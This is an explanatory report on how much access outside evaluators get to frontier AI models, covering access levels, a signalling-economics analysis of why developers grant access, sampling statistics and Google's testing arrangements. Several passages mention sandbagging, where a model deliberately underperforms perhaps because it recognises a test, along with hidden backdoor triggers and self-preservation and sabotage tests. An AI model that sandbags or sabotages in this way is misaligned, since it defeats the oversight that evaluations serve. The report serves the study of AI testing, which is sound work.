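# How Deep Evaluators' Access to AI Models Goes, and What Granting It Shows About a Developer

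## What outside testers of AI models are given, level by level

External evaluation of AI models is testing by organisations other than the companies that build them. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable of their day. Most of it also looks for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it might act against the wishes of the people running it. The company that builds the model (the developer) decides what access the outside organisation (the evaluator) gets. Some evaluators have had a few days to send questions through an online interface, while others have recently begun to work with access close to that of the developer's own staff.

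### How a developer builds and releases a model

A language model takes in text and produces text one short piece, or token, at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start as random values. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, has it guess each next token, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve later guesses. Gradients are the numbers that give the direction and size of each adjustment. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model, which is one reason the leading developers keep them on their own servers.

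Activations are the internal values that the model computes while processing a particular input, so they change from one question to the next, while the weights stay the same. Researchers study activations to learn what happens between question and answer. The developer also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

A model that only predicts text makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems, and refuse requests for help with serious harm. A helpful-only model is trained the same way, but without learning to refuse. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The public often sees only a summary of it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of chosen examples. A customer might use it to make a model better at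 drafting contracts, but it can also remove refusals.

The developer places safety filters around the finished model. These filters, which engineers usually call classifiers, are separate programs that screen what users send in and what the model sends back. A released model may therefore fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge, because it was trained to refuse, because a filter blocked the exchange, or because of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). These cases can look alike from outside, and the difference matters because a determined user may find a way round a filter but cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks.

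The public then reaches the model through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send prompts and collect answers. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint shortly before release.

### Who tests from outside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. TIME reported that its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. Most of METR's funding comes from donations. It has taken no money from AI companies, though they give it a good deal of free model usage. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google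 DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly working against their developers to pursue goals nobody intended. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave and why.

Two governments run their own evaluators. Britain's began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and is much smaller, with $10 million a year. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an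 Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several kinds of tests. Some are sets of questions marked by software, and others are longer tasks in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Experts also probe models by hand, and some studies compare how people do on a task with and without a model's help. Much of the work is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Evaluators reword prompts, build supporting software around the model, fine-tune it and look for ways past its safeguards. The institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get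 as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. It also thought the science too young for an outside test to certify any system as safe.

Most of this testing began as a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI says its work with outside testers began with the launch of GPT-4 in 2023 and includes independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's own methods and hands-on probing by subject experts. The AI Security Institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In August 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still defended that arrangement but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the United States, ABC News reported that the safety pact leading companies joined in September 2026 is also voluntary, and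 that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

Evaluators know that they depend on developers' goodwill for access. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said of the companies in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Chan attributed short testing windows and limited interfaces to this dependence. A developer that gives access as a favour can give less next time. But because the developer was free to refuse, its choice to grant access can reveal something about it.

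### How the argument over access began

By 2023 developers were releasing their best models through interfaces while keeping the weights and code private. This limited misuse but also prevented much safety research. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) explored a research API that would give trusted outsiders the minimum access their work required. To determine that minimum, they reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers. They sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background such as the training data and earlier snapshots of the model.

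Bucknall and Trager found that many evaluations of the time needed only the ability to sample from a model, preferably after some fine-tuning, because they measured behaviour. Research on how models work inside needed far more access, often including the ability to change a model's internal values and observe the effects. The researchers they interviewed wanted evaluation to move towards studying models' internals, but disagreed about whether the methods would ever be good enough.

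A few months later, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued more strongly for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They borrowed three terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights. They added their own term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents, code, data and the developer's internal test results.

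The argument against relying on black-box access was roughly as follows. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators must guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. They miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. An evaluator who sees only the final output cannot study the filters and the model separately. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

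As far as was publicly known, voluntary audits up to January 2024 had consisted of black-box testing and limited paperwork. Some in the industry preferred this. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which claimed in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing.

### Three dimensions and three levels

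*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides depth of access into three separate dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time. A developer can be generous with one and restrictive with another, and the generosity does not make up for the restriction. Detailed information about training is of little use to a team with four days to read it, and testers who have the full dataset but cannot see the model's activations will not find a backdoor that shows up only there.

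From these dimensions they built three access levels.

**AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model before release, see its chain of thought, and turn the safety filters on and off. The evaluator also gets checkpoints from various points in training and a helpful-only version of the model. The developer supplies the system prompt, lists the model's tools and permissions, and outlines what the training data included and excluded. It also makes assertions about its own test results, including any that conflict, and describes its safety measures. The evaluator has at least 20 business days.

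**AL2** adds grey-box access. The evaluator may fine-tune the model on data it chooses and change the procedure that picks each next token. The evaluator can also see how the filters responded and the log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated the tokens it produced. The developer explains its own evaluation methods in detail and shares non-public settings. The minimum time stays at 20 business days.

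**AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can view and change the model's internal states, read the gradients, and test the filters directly. It can also fine-tune the model with a custom loss function, a formula it writes to set what training rewards and punishes. The developer shares its full internal reports and test transcripts, a detailed breakdown of its datasets, and its rules on which employees may access the model. The evaluator gets more than 20 business days.

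Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and judged that AL2 was already "clearly within reach" for developers. AL3 was more of a proposal, and they wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

The levels are not cleanly separated, and fine-tuning is the clearest example. Like Casper and colleagues before them, Charnock and colleagues define white-box access in their text as including the ability to fine-tune. But their table of methods lists unfiltered fine-tuning as grey-box and reserves only custom-loss fine-tuning for white-box. The table is closer to practice, since a developer can run a fine-tuning job for an outsider through an interface without exposing the model's activations. But anyone who reads that an evaluator had "grey-box access"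 still has to ask whether that included fine-tuning the model or only seeing its output probabilities.

AL1 is also meant to provide only minimal information, yet it includes the safety filters' design and performance figures, which the same authors elsewhere class as "substantial" disclosure. Even AL3 doesn't require the developer to hand over a copy of the model's weights. The authors note that an evaluator can do white-box work through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

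Actual evaluations also fit the scheme badly. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was too little time to meet AL1, whatever other access the evaluators received. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often shared one interface with other testing teams and quickly hit its usage limits. The labels for access levels are not yet standard either. In April 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, still recommended that everyone adopt a shared taxonomy.

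The three levels do not cover a newer form of access. According to Apollo Research, frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

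The table lists separately each thing a developer can give outside testers, from the least access to a place inside the company. The order is rough, because a developer may grant a later item and refuse an earlier one.

| Form of access | What the developer hands over | Place in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | An interface for sending prompts and reading answers | AL1 |
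| Versions without safeguards, and retraining | A helpful-only model or one with its filters off; the right to fine-tune | AL1 for the versions, AL2 for fine-tuning, AL3 with a custom loss function |
| Reasoning | The raw reasoning trace instead of a summary | AL1 |
| Internals and weights | Activations and gradients, or at the extreme a copy of the weights | AL3, except for the copy, which has no level |
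| Version and time | Checkpoints from during training, and weeks of work instead of days | AL1, with more than 20 business days at AL3 |
| Work inside the company | Tools and information close to those of the developer's own staff | None |

Charnock and colleagues ranked their levels of access by what each lets an evaluator find out and by the security risk it brings. A developer with something to hide might rank the same kinds of access quite differently, and might be far more willing to share log-probabilities than to share a helpful-only model. Every developer in this field has published promises about safety, but granting access is harder than making a promise. Does a developer that grants more access show that it means what it promised?

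## How granting access can show that a developer means its safety promises

Granting testers access may be harder than making a safety promise, but that difficulty alone is weak evidence that a developer means its promises. If developers that don't mean their promises would also grant access, granting it doesn't distinguish them from developers that do. Economists call this kind of problem signalling. One party knows something about itself that another wants to know, but its word isn't convincing because anyone could say the same.

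In what follows, a committed developer is one that would make real sacrifices to keep its safety promises, such as holding back a profitable model. An uncommitted developer makes the same promises but would not make the sacrifices. These two types are enough to work out the logic, but they simplify real companies. A company may be serious about biological weapons and careless about security, and its leaders may disagree.

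### Why a signal must cost one type more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) models employers who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group half as much, counting time and effort as well as money. Education does not make anyone more productive in this model, so an employer has reason to pay for it only as a sign of how productive an applicant already is.

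Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*, which is less than the 1 available without it whenever *y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the more productive workers to get the education, as the employer wants. Economists call this outcome separating, and they call it pooling when both types act alike and an observer cannot tell them apart.

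The split comes entirely from the difference in costs. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, however high that cost was. Spence called the difference a critical assumption and noted that it can hold for one quality and fail for another, so education might be a useful signal for some jobs but not others.

Spence's workers may get educated because it pays, without meaning to signal anything, and the employer still learns something about them. Similarly, a developer might invite evaluators because it wants expert testing at little cost and still reveal something about itself. But Spence's employer can correct its beliefs about education by watching how the people it hires perform. Outsiders have few chances to see how committed a developer is before some promise becomes hard to keep, so they could be wrong for years about what access proves.

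### When granting access separates developers

Spence did not write about AI, and no known study has measured whether granting access distinguishes developers who are committed to their safety promises from those who are not. Applying his model to AI developers is therefore untested, but the reasoning takes only a few steps.

Let *B* be the value to a developer of being believed to be committed, which could include government contracts, easier hiring or lighter regulation. Granting access separates the two types of developer when its total downside is at most *B* for the committed developer and more than *B* for the uncommitted one. The committed developer then grants access, and the uncommitted one refuses.

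The total cost has two parts. The common cost, *k*, falls equally on both types. It covers such things as staff time, security work and the engineering of an interface. The exposure cost is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that access reveals something damaging and *L* is the damage if it does. Writing *p*(c) and *p*(u) for the committed and uncommitted developer's chances, the separating condition is:

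*k* + *p*(c) × *L* ≤ *B* < *k* + *p*(u) × *L*

A cost that is the same for both developers cannot separate them on its own. Suppose that evaluators could find nothing damaging at either company. Granting access would then cost each developer *k*, and separation would require *k* to be at most *B*, so that one grants access, and also more than *B*, so that the other refuses. Raising *k* would not help, because both developers would stop granting access at the same point.

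The exception is when the two types value a reputation for commitment differently. If granting access costs 12, a developer that values the reputation at 15 will grant it and one that values it at 10 will not. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, gives a reason why a committed developer might value it more. Companies cut corners partly because they expect rivals to, and good evidence that one company is taking precautions makes it easier for the others to do the same. A developer that cares about safety values that effect as well as the commercial benefit. But an uncommitted developer might instead value the reputation more, because a company with a poor record may need it most, and then the uncommitted developer would be the one to grant access.

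So the argument depends mostly on exposure, and on *p* being higher for the uncommitted developer. This is plausible, since a company unwilling to do what its promises require has probably skipped some of the work, and an evaluator with enough access may notice. But it is far from certain, because a sincere developer's model may have a problem the developer didn't expect, and a careless developer may be lucky enough to have none that the evaluator finds. Exposure also depends on what the evaluator examines. Testing a model's knowledge of biology may reveal that a developer cut corners on biology, but not how well it guards the model's weights.

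### A worked example

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They are invented to show how the condition behaves, with *B* set at 10 for both types.

| Access granted | Common cost *k* | Chance of a damaging finding *p* (committed / uncommitted) | Damage *L* | Total cost (committed / uncommitted) | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | 1 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 20 | 2 / 3 | Both |
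| Deep access, findings published | 5 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 20 | 7 / 17 | Only the committed developer |
| A copy of the weights | 15 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 20 | 17 / 29 | Neither |
| Deep access, developer controls publication | 5 | 0.1 / 0.6 | 4 | 5.4 / 7.4 | Both |

Granting black-box access doesn't show that a developer is committed, because an uncommitted developer would also gain from granting it. Its risk of a damaging finding is twice the committed developer's but still small, so it gives up 3 for a reputation worth 10. Handing over the weights doesn't distinguish the two developers either, because neither would do it. The burden they share, which here includes the risk that someone steals the weights, already outweighs the value of the reputation. An observer who took this refusal as proof of bad faith would be wrong about the committed developer.

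Deep access with publication separates the committed developer, which gives up 7, from the uncommitted one, which gives up 17, for any *B* from 7 up to, but not including, 17. Black-box access would separate them only if *B* lay between 2 and 3. Outsiders can't observe *B*, so they would find it hard to rely on a signal that works only within such a narrow range.

In the last row, the evaluator has the same access and is just as likely to find something, but the developer can keep the finding out of the public report. The damage, *L*, falls from 20 to 4, so granting access becomes worthwhile even for the uncommitted developer. With these figures, any control over publication that lowers the damage to about 8 is enough to stop access from distinguishing a committed developer from an uncommitted one. An agreement about who may publish what can therefore undo the effect of very deep access,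 which matters when reading the agreements developers have signed.

### Rewards and imitation

The value of the reputation, *B*, can also change, and raising it can make a good signal uninformative. If a government made contracts conditional on deep access and *B* rose to 20, the uncommitted developer would accept the exposure and grant deep access with publication, just as the committed one does. Handing over the weights would then be the act that distinguishes them.

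Rosenstock (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* using evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when some strategies do better than others. The paper is about the ways AI developers show, or appear to show, that their work benefits society, including agreeing to independent audits. Once people reward a signal separately from the quality it is meant to show, others start sending it for the reward. Rosenstock's example is a colonial British bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

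Rosenstock also asks how easily an impostor could send a given signal. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, and a slow gazelle cannot easily copy the leap. Harmless frogs, however, do copy the bright colours that poisonous frogs use as a signal. She treats what a sender gives up to send a signal and how hard the signal is to fake as two views of much the same thing. In a model she developed with Cailin O'Connor, either could sustain cooperation against deceivers, provided the same parties met often enough.

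A developer will struggle to fake a clean result when evaluators choose their own tests and work on the real model, but faking one is easier when the developer chooses which version they test, limits their questions and approves the wording of their findings. Rosenstock also warns that developers may "launder" signals through academic or government channels, so that people give commercial claims some of the trust they place in those institutions. A developer could use a brief test by a government institute in this way even if the institute reported the test's limits honestly, because many people will hear only that the government tested the model.

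### Four ways of paying for credibility

Scholars of international relations study the same problem in threats and alliances. Governments bluff, so a rival needs a reason to believe them. For years the field worked with two mechanisms, which James Fearon described in 1997. A government could spend money it would never get back, or it could arrange to suffer if it broke its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the government takes the loss and in whether the loss depends on what it does later. Varying the two separately gives four mechanisms.

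Quek then tested them on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. The threat used one of the four mechanisms, at a stated cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | How the sender pays | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
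|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, with no way of recovering the money | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | Over time, whether or not it keeps its word | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, low-cost signals were no more credible than no-cost ones, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. But for reducible costs, credibility clearly rose with each increase in cost. The evidence for installment costs is weak. High-cost signals were modestly more credible than low-cost ones (*p* = 0.040), but the difference between high-cost and no-cost signals could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.147).

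A sender at zero cost is in the same position under all four mechanisms, yet the average ratings in the first column run from 3.11 to 4.45. In three of the four experiments, that spread is larger than the effect of going from zero to high cost. The wording of each scenario evidently affected the ratings a good deal, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The participants were also members of the public judging imaginary countries, and nobody has shown that the pattern carries over to regulators judging AI companies. If it does, a developer would gain little credibility from allowing a few days of limited testing.

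Quek notes that most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost. Access to AI models also mixes them. A secure interface for evaluators is largely a sunk cost, and the staff who support them for months are an installment cost. A public pledge to allow testing ties the developer's hands. Tools for inspecting a model's internals may be a reducible cost, since a developer that does the safety work it promised will need them anyway.

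Sunk and installment costs mostly belong to the common cost in the access model, because both types of developer bear them equally. Exposure is closer to tied hands, since it mainly hurts a developer that has failed to do what it said. A developer may also stop paying installment costs, so access promised for next year is a weaker signal than access already given, unless a contract or something similar penalizes withdrawal.

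In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied the four mechanisms to AI. Its example of tied hands was public commitments to test and evaluate models. It classed large investments in testing infrastructure as sunk costs, along with licensing and registration requirements for algorithms. It classed sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for the use of chips in data centres as installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The brief warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that disclosing more to gain credibility can conflict with privacy and security.

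One of its case studies covered companies that had gone beyond public statements. OpenAI had published a system card, a document about a model's risks and testing, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET counted Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost that made its safety commitments more credible. The case is weaker than it looks under the separating condition, because an uncommitted developer with the same chatbot would have lost the same revenue. The delay distinguishes Anthropic from such a developer only if Anthropic placed a higher value on its reputation or on the restraint itself. It may well have done so, but the size of the loss doesn't show whether it did.

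In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used the four mechanisms to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties they found also apply to companies. First, a sender's type is fixed in the usual models, but governments change their leaders and leaders change their minds. Second, if the eventual gains from breaking a promise are large enough, an actor with bad intentions can accept the burden of behaving well until then. A company that expected its next few models to be enormously valuable might tolerate deep access, and even an embarrassing report, if that kept regulators away in the meantime. The access it had granted would then be poor evidence of how it would behave when the stakes were higher.

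### What the findings can show

Both the decision to grant access and the evaluators' findings provide information. The findings can be informative even when access was so easy to grant that every developer granted it.

Economists usually treat this as a separate problem, called verifiable disclosure, in which a seller knows the quality of its product and can either prove it or keep quiet. The classic analyses from 1981, one by Paul Milgrom and the other by Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, concluded that nearly every seller will provide proof if it is free to do so and buyers are alert.

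Suppose five developers' safety work deserves grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best, and an evaluator given access can confirm each grade. If no developer grants access, outsiders assume each one deserves the average, 3. The developers with grades 4 and 5 therefore do better by granting it. Outsiders then know that the other three have grades 1 to 3 and assume an average of 2, so the developer with grade 3 grants access as well. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with grade 2 does the same. Only the developer with grade 1 still refuses, and outsiders can infer its grade from the refusal.

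This argument holds even if access is easy to grant, but the depth of access still matters because a shallow test may reveal little. Suppose someone thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted, and uses the chances of a damaging finding from the worked example. If both types must allow black-box testing and it finds nothing damaging, the probability that the developer is committed rises from 50% to only 51%. If both must allow deep access and publication, a clean result raises it to 69%, while a damaging finding lowers it to 14%.

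The worked example assumed that a developer with control over publication can reduce the damage from a finding from 20 to 4 by withholding it. That reduction depends on outsiders not noticing that a report is missing, or not knowing how to interpret its absence. If they know that an evaluation took place and see no report, they can treat the missing report as bad news, and the developer gains much less by withholding the finding.

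There are good reasons to expect that they often won't. The National Restaurant Association strongly opposed Los Angeles County's 1998 plan to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. If customers already assumed the worst of any restaurant that kept its grade private, most restaurants would have had little to fear from the plan.

One reason is the cost of proving a grade. Suppose, in the example of the five developers, that this cost is 1.2. The developers with grades 4 and 5 still let the evaluator in. The developer with grade 3 would be left with 1.8 after that cost, which is less than the 2 that outsiders assume of the silent group, so it stays silent. Silence now covers grades 1 to 3, and outsiders can't use it to tell a respectable developer from the worst one. This is likely to be common, because deep access to a frontier model costs much more than posting a hygiene grade.

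Silence can also have an innocent explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details of a developer's safety work are legitimately confidential. Brundage points out that companies, including careful ones, worry that sharing too much will hurt them commercially, reputationally and legally. Evaluators have limited staff and may never have asked for access. A developer may also be silent about a danger because it has not tested its model for it, and outsiders cannot easily tell such ignorance from concealment.

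The audience also matters. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) modelled a single firm selling to people, only some of whom knew that the product might have harmful effects. The larger the share who did not know, the less likely the firm was to disclose. Few people outside the field know that an evaluator can ask for a helpful-only model or for a model's activations, and people who have never heard of such access cannot fault a developer for not granting it. Even an audience that suspects bias may fail to correct for it. *Ethics and Illusions* (Barrios, Bertomeu and colleagues, 2024) found that buyers consistently struggled to undo the bias in sellers' reports when the sellers had made ethical declarations.

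Finally, auditors have to be given the model that customers use. Brundage mentions that a lab might deceptively choose which model to show its auditors. A clean result would then be true of the model they tested, but customers would learn little from it about the one they use.

Brundage suggests that governments could require developers to share certain information, so that no company takes a commercial risk by going first. Under such a law, granting access would no longer show that a developer means its safety promises, because it would have no choice, but outsiders could still learn from the findings. Lawmakers would need to choose the requirement with some care, because a developer that must disclose whatever it knows about its models has a reason to avoid finding out. Staying ignorant would not protect a developer that must admit evaluators, because they run their own tests.

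## Querying the model through an interface

Black-box access gives an evaluator roughly what a paying customer has. The developer issues an API key, a password that the evaluator's software sends with every request. The evaluator brings its own tasks, such as questions about handling viruses in a laboratory or a computer system to break into. Its software sends each task more than once, often many times, and stores the answers, because a model usually picks each token partly at random and may fail on one attempt but succeed on the next.

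The evaluator then has to score the answers. Software can mark a multiple-choice question or check whether the model obtained a hidden file. Free text needs an expert, or a second model with a marking guide, and either can make mistakes. The share of attempts that succeed is the evaluator's estimate of the model's success rate.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested an unreleased OpenAI model at least ten times on VCT, a test of virology methods that could be used for good or harm. The model scored 52.0% (±0.3 points), beating every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio reported no refusals, so refusals did not lower the score.

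### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. Even at that rate, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one success. An evaluator has to estimate the rate from *n* attempts. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate.

| Attempts | Successes to expect | Standard error | Chance of seeing no success at all | Highest true rate that fits zero successes |
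|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.9 points | 36% | 14% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 points | 0.6% | 3% |
| 500 | 25 | 1.0 point | practically nil | 0.6% |

With 20 attempts, the evaluator has more than a one in three chance of reporting that the model failed every time. The last column gives the highest true success rate at which all the attempts would still fail at least 5% of the time. Twenty straight failures therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds on one attempt in eight. If the evaluator sees one success in 20, as expected, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 24%. With 25 successes in 500, it runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

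This is why a developer's rate limits, its caps on how much a user may send in a minute or a day, matter so much. Suppose, to use ordinary figures, that each attempt at a hacking task takes 200 requests and the developer allows 10,000 requests a day. The evaluator can make 50 attempts a day, or 250 in five days. Spread over ten tasks, that is 25 attempts each, and the results will be nearly as vague as those in the top row of the table. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on a commercial product may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. Log-probabilities would save some of this work, because they let an evaluator estimate the model's performance directly instead of by repeated sampling, but they belong to grey-box access.

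Repeating a task also shows only how the model does on that task. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests in which the company asked its model each multiple-choice question several times and shuffled the options, because models can favour an answer for its position. That removes some noise but can't show how the model would do on questions outside the test. Google also reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests, but solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. If those 13 were a random sample of such challenges, the result would still be consistent with a model that can solve one in five challenges of that kind.

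### Three grades of the same interface

"API access" can mean three different arrangements, and reports of outside testing often run them together.

The least generous form of access is the public product after release. The evaluator signs up like anyone else and gets the same filters and usage caps. Whatever it finds comes too late to affect the decision to release. This kind of testing is no sign of commitment, because the developer gives the evaluator only what it offers everyone. Its one real advantage is freedom to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, that evaluators who test the released model independently may publish without OpenAI's approval. Those who test before release work under a confidentiality agreement and need permission to publish.

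A developer can also give evaluators the same interface before release, with the filters and caps that apply to customers. This doesn't make the measurements more precise, but it lets evaluators report problems while the developer can still act on them.

The most useful grade of access combines early access with higher request limits, so an evaluator can run hundreds of attempts instead of dozens. Agent tasks use up requests quickly, so the higher limits may determine whether the evaluator has a result to report.

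In all three, every test question passes through the developer's servers, so the developer could keep the questions and train its next model to answer them. The EU's code of practice therefore bars developers that sign it from storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission. Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai say they don't keep this material, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. Evaluators working through an interface can't verify that the developers do as they say.

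### What querying finds and what it misses

Querying is good at finding behavior that a model readily shows. If a model breaks into a test system, evaluators need no further access to prove that it can. The same is true of harmful answers that a tester can get by slightly rewording a request. For example, outside testers queried Gemini 3 Pro while posing as people seeking chemical or biological weapons. They found that the model might save trained users some time but did little for less trained ones, and sometimes set them back.

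Failures are much harder to interpret, even when no refusal or filter caused them. The evaluator may have worded the task badly or given the model poor tools. The model may also have been sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability), perhaps because it recognised the test. More attempts don't reduce any of these problems. If a model sandbags and fails on all 500 attempts, the evaluator will report with high confidence that its success rate is below 0.6%.

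A clean result is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test was more likely to catch that ability. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 30% chance that a model has the ability. If the test would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If refusals, weak prompting and possible sandbagging mean the test would catch it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. Black-box testers seldom know which case applies, so their failure to find a danger is weak evidence that it is absent.

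Querying also shows what a model did, but not why. Evaluators can partly explain the behaviour through experiments. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for behaviour such as self-preservation, it checked its results with ablations, in which a tester changes or removes one feature of the scenario to see whether the behaviour changes. If a model stops sabotaging a task once the threat of replacement is removed, the threat probably contributed to the sabotage. But two models can respond to the same change for different reasons, and their answers alone may never be enough to distinguish those reasons.

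### Google's arrangements

Google has described its black-box arrangements in more detail than most developers. In early 2024, it gave outside groups access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", according to the technical report, which miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The groups had a chat page and an API and could turn the safety filters down or off. They also met regularly with Google's teams to present their work and get feedback.

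Google told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access it gave any outside evaluator to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 was black-box access through the API with the filters off. The longest continuous access lasted more than three weeks and at most five. Google capped each evaluator's requests according to need, but the caps were higher than those for the public or business customers. Google paid the evaluators and let them choose their own methods. They had much less control over what the public heard about the tests, because Google's staff reviewed the results, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports.

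It is less clear what "before release" meant in this case. The version Google named was a preview labelled 05-06, apparently for 6 May. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against Google's handling of the launch, says the public had free access to an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March, six weeks earlier. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had published no safety report because the model was labelled experimental. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups were concerned Google was failing its commitments by releasing models in a novel way. A developer that calls its launch an experiment can describe later testing as pre-release, even though evaluators can no longer warn anyone before the public gets the model.

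In November 2025, Google said that independent specialist groups had tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro using methods they chose themselves. Their findings agreed with Google's and fed into its decision that the model had not reached any of Google's danger thresholds. Google did not name the groups. Mowshowitz objected that this left nothing to verify, since known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release. Outsiders also can't give a developer credit for access they can't confirm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation, and another on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms.

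### Cheap to grant, awkward to refuse

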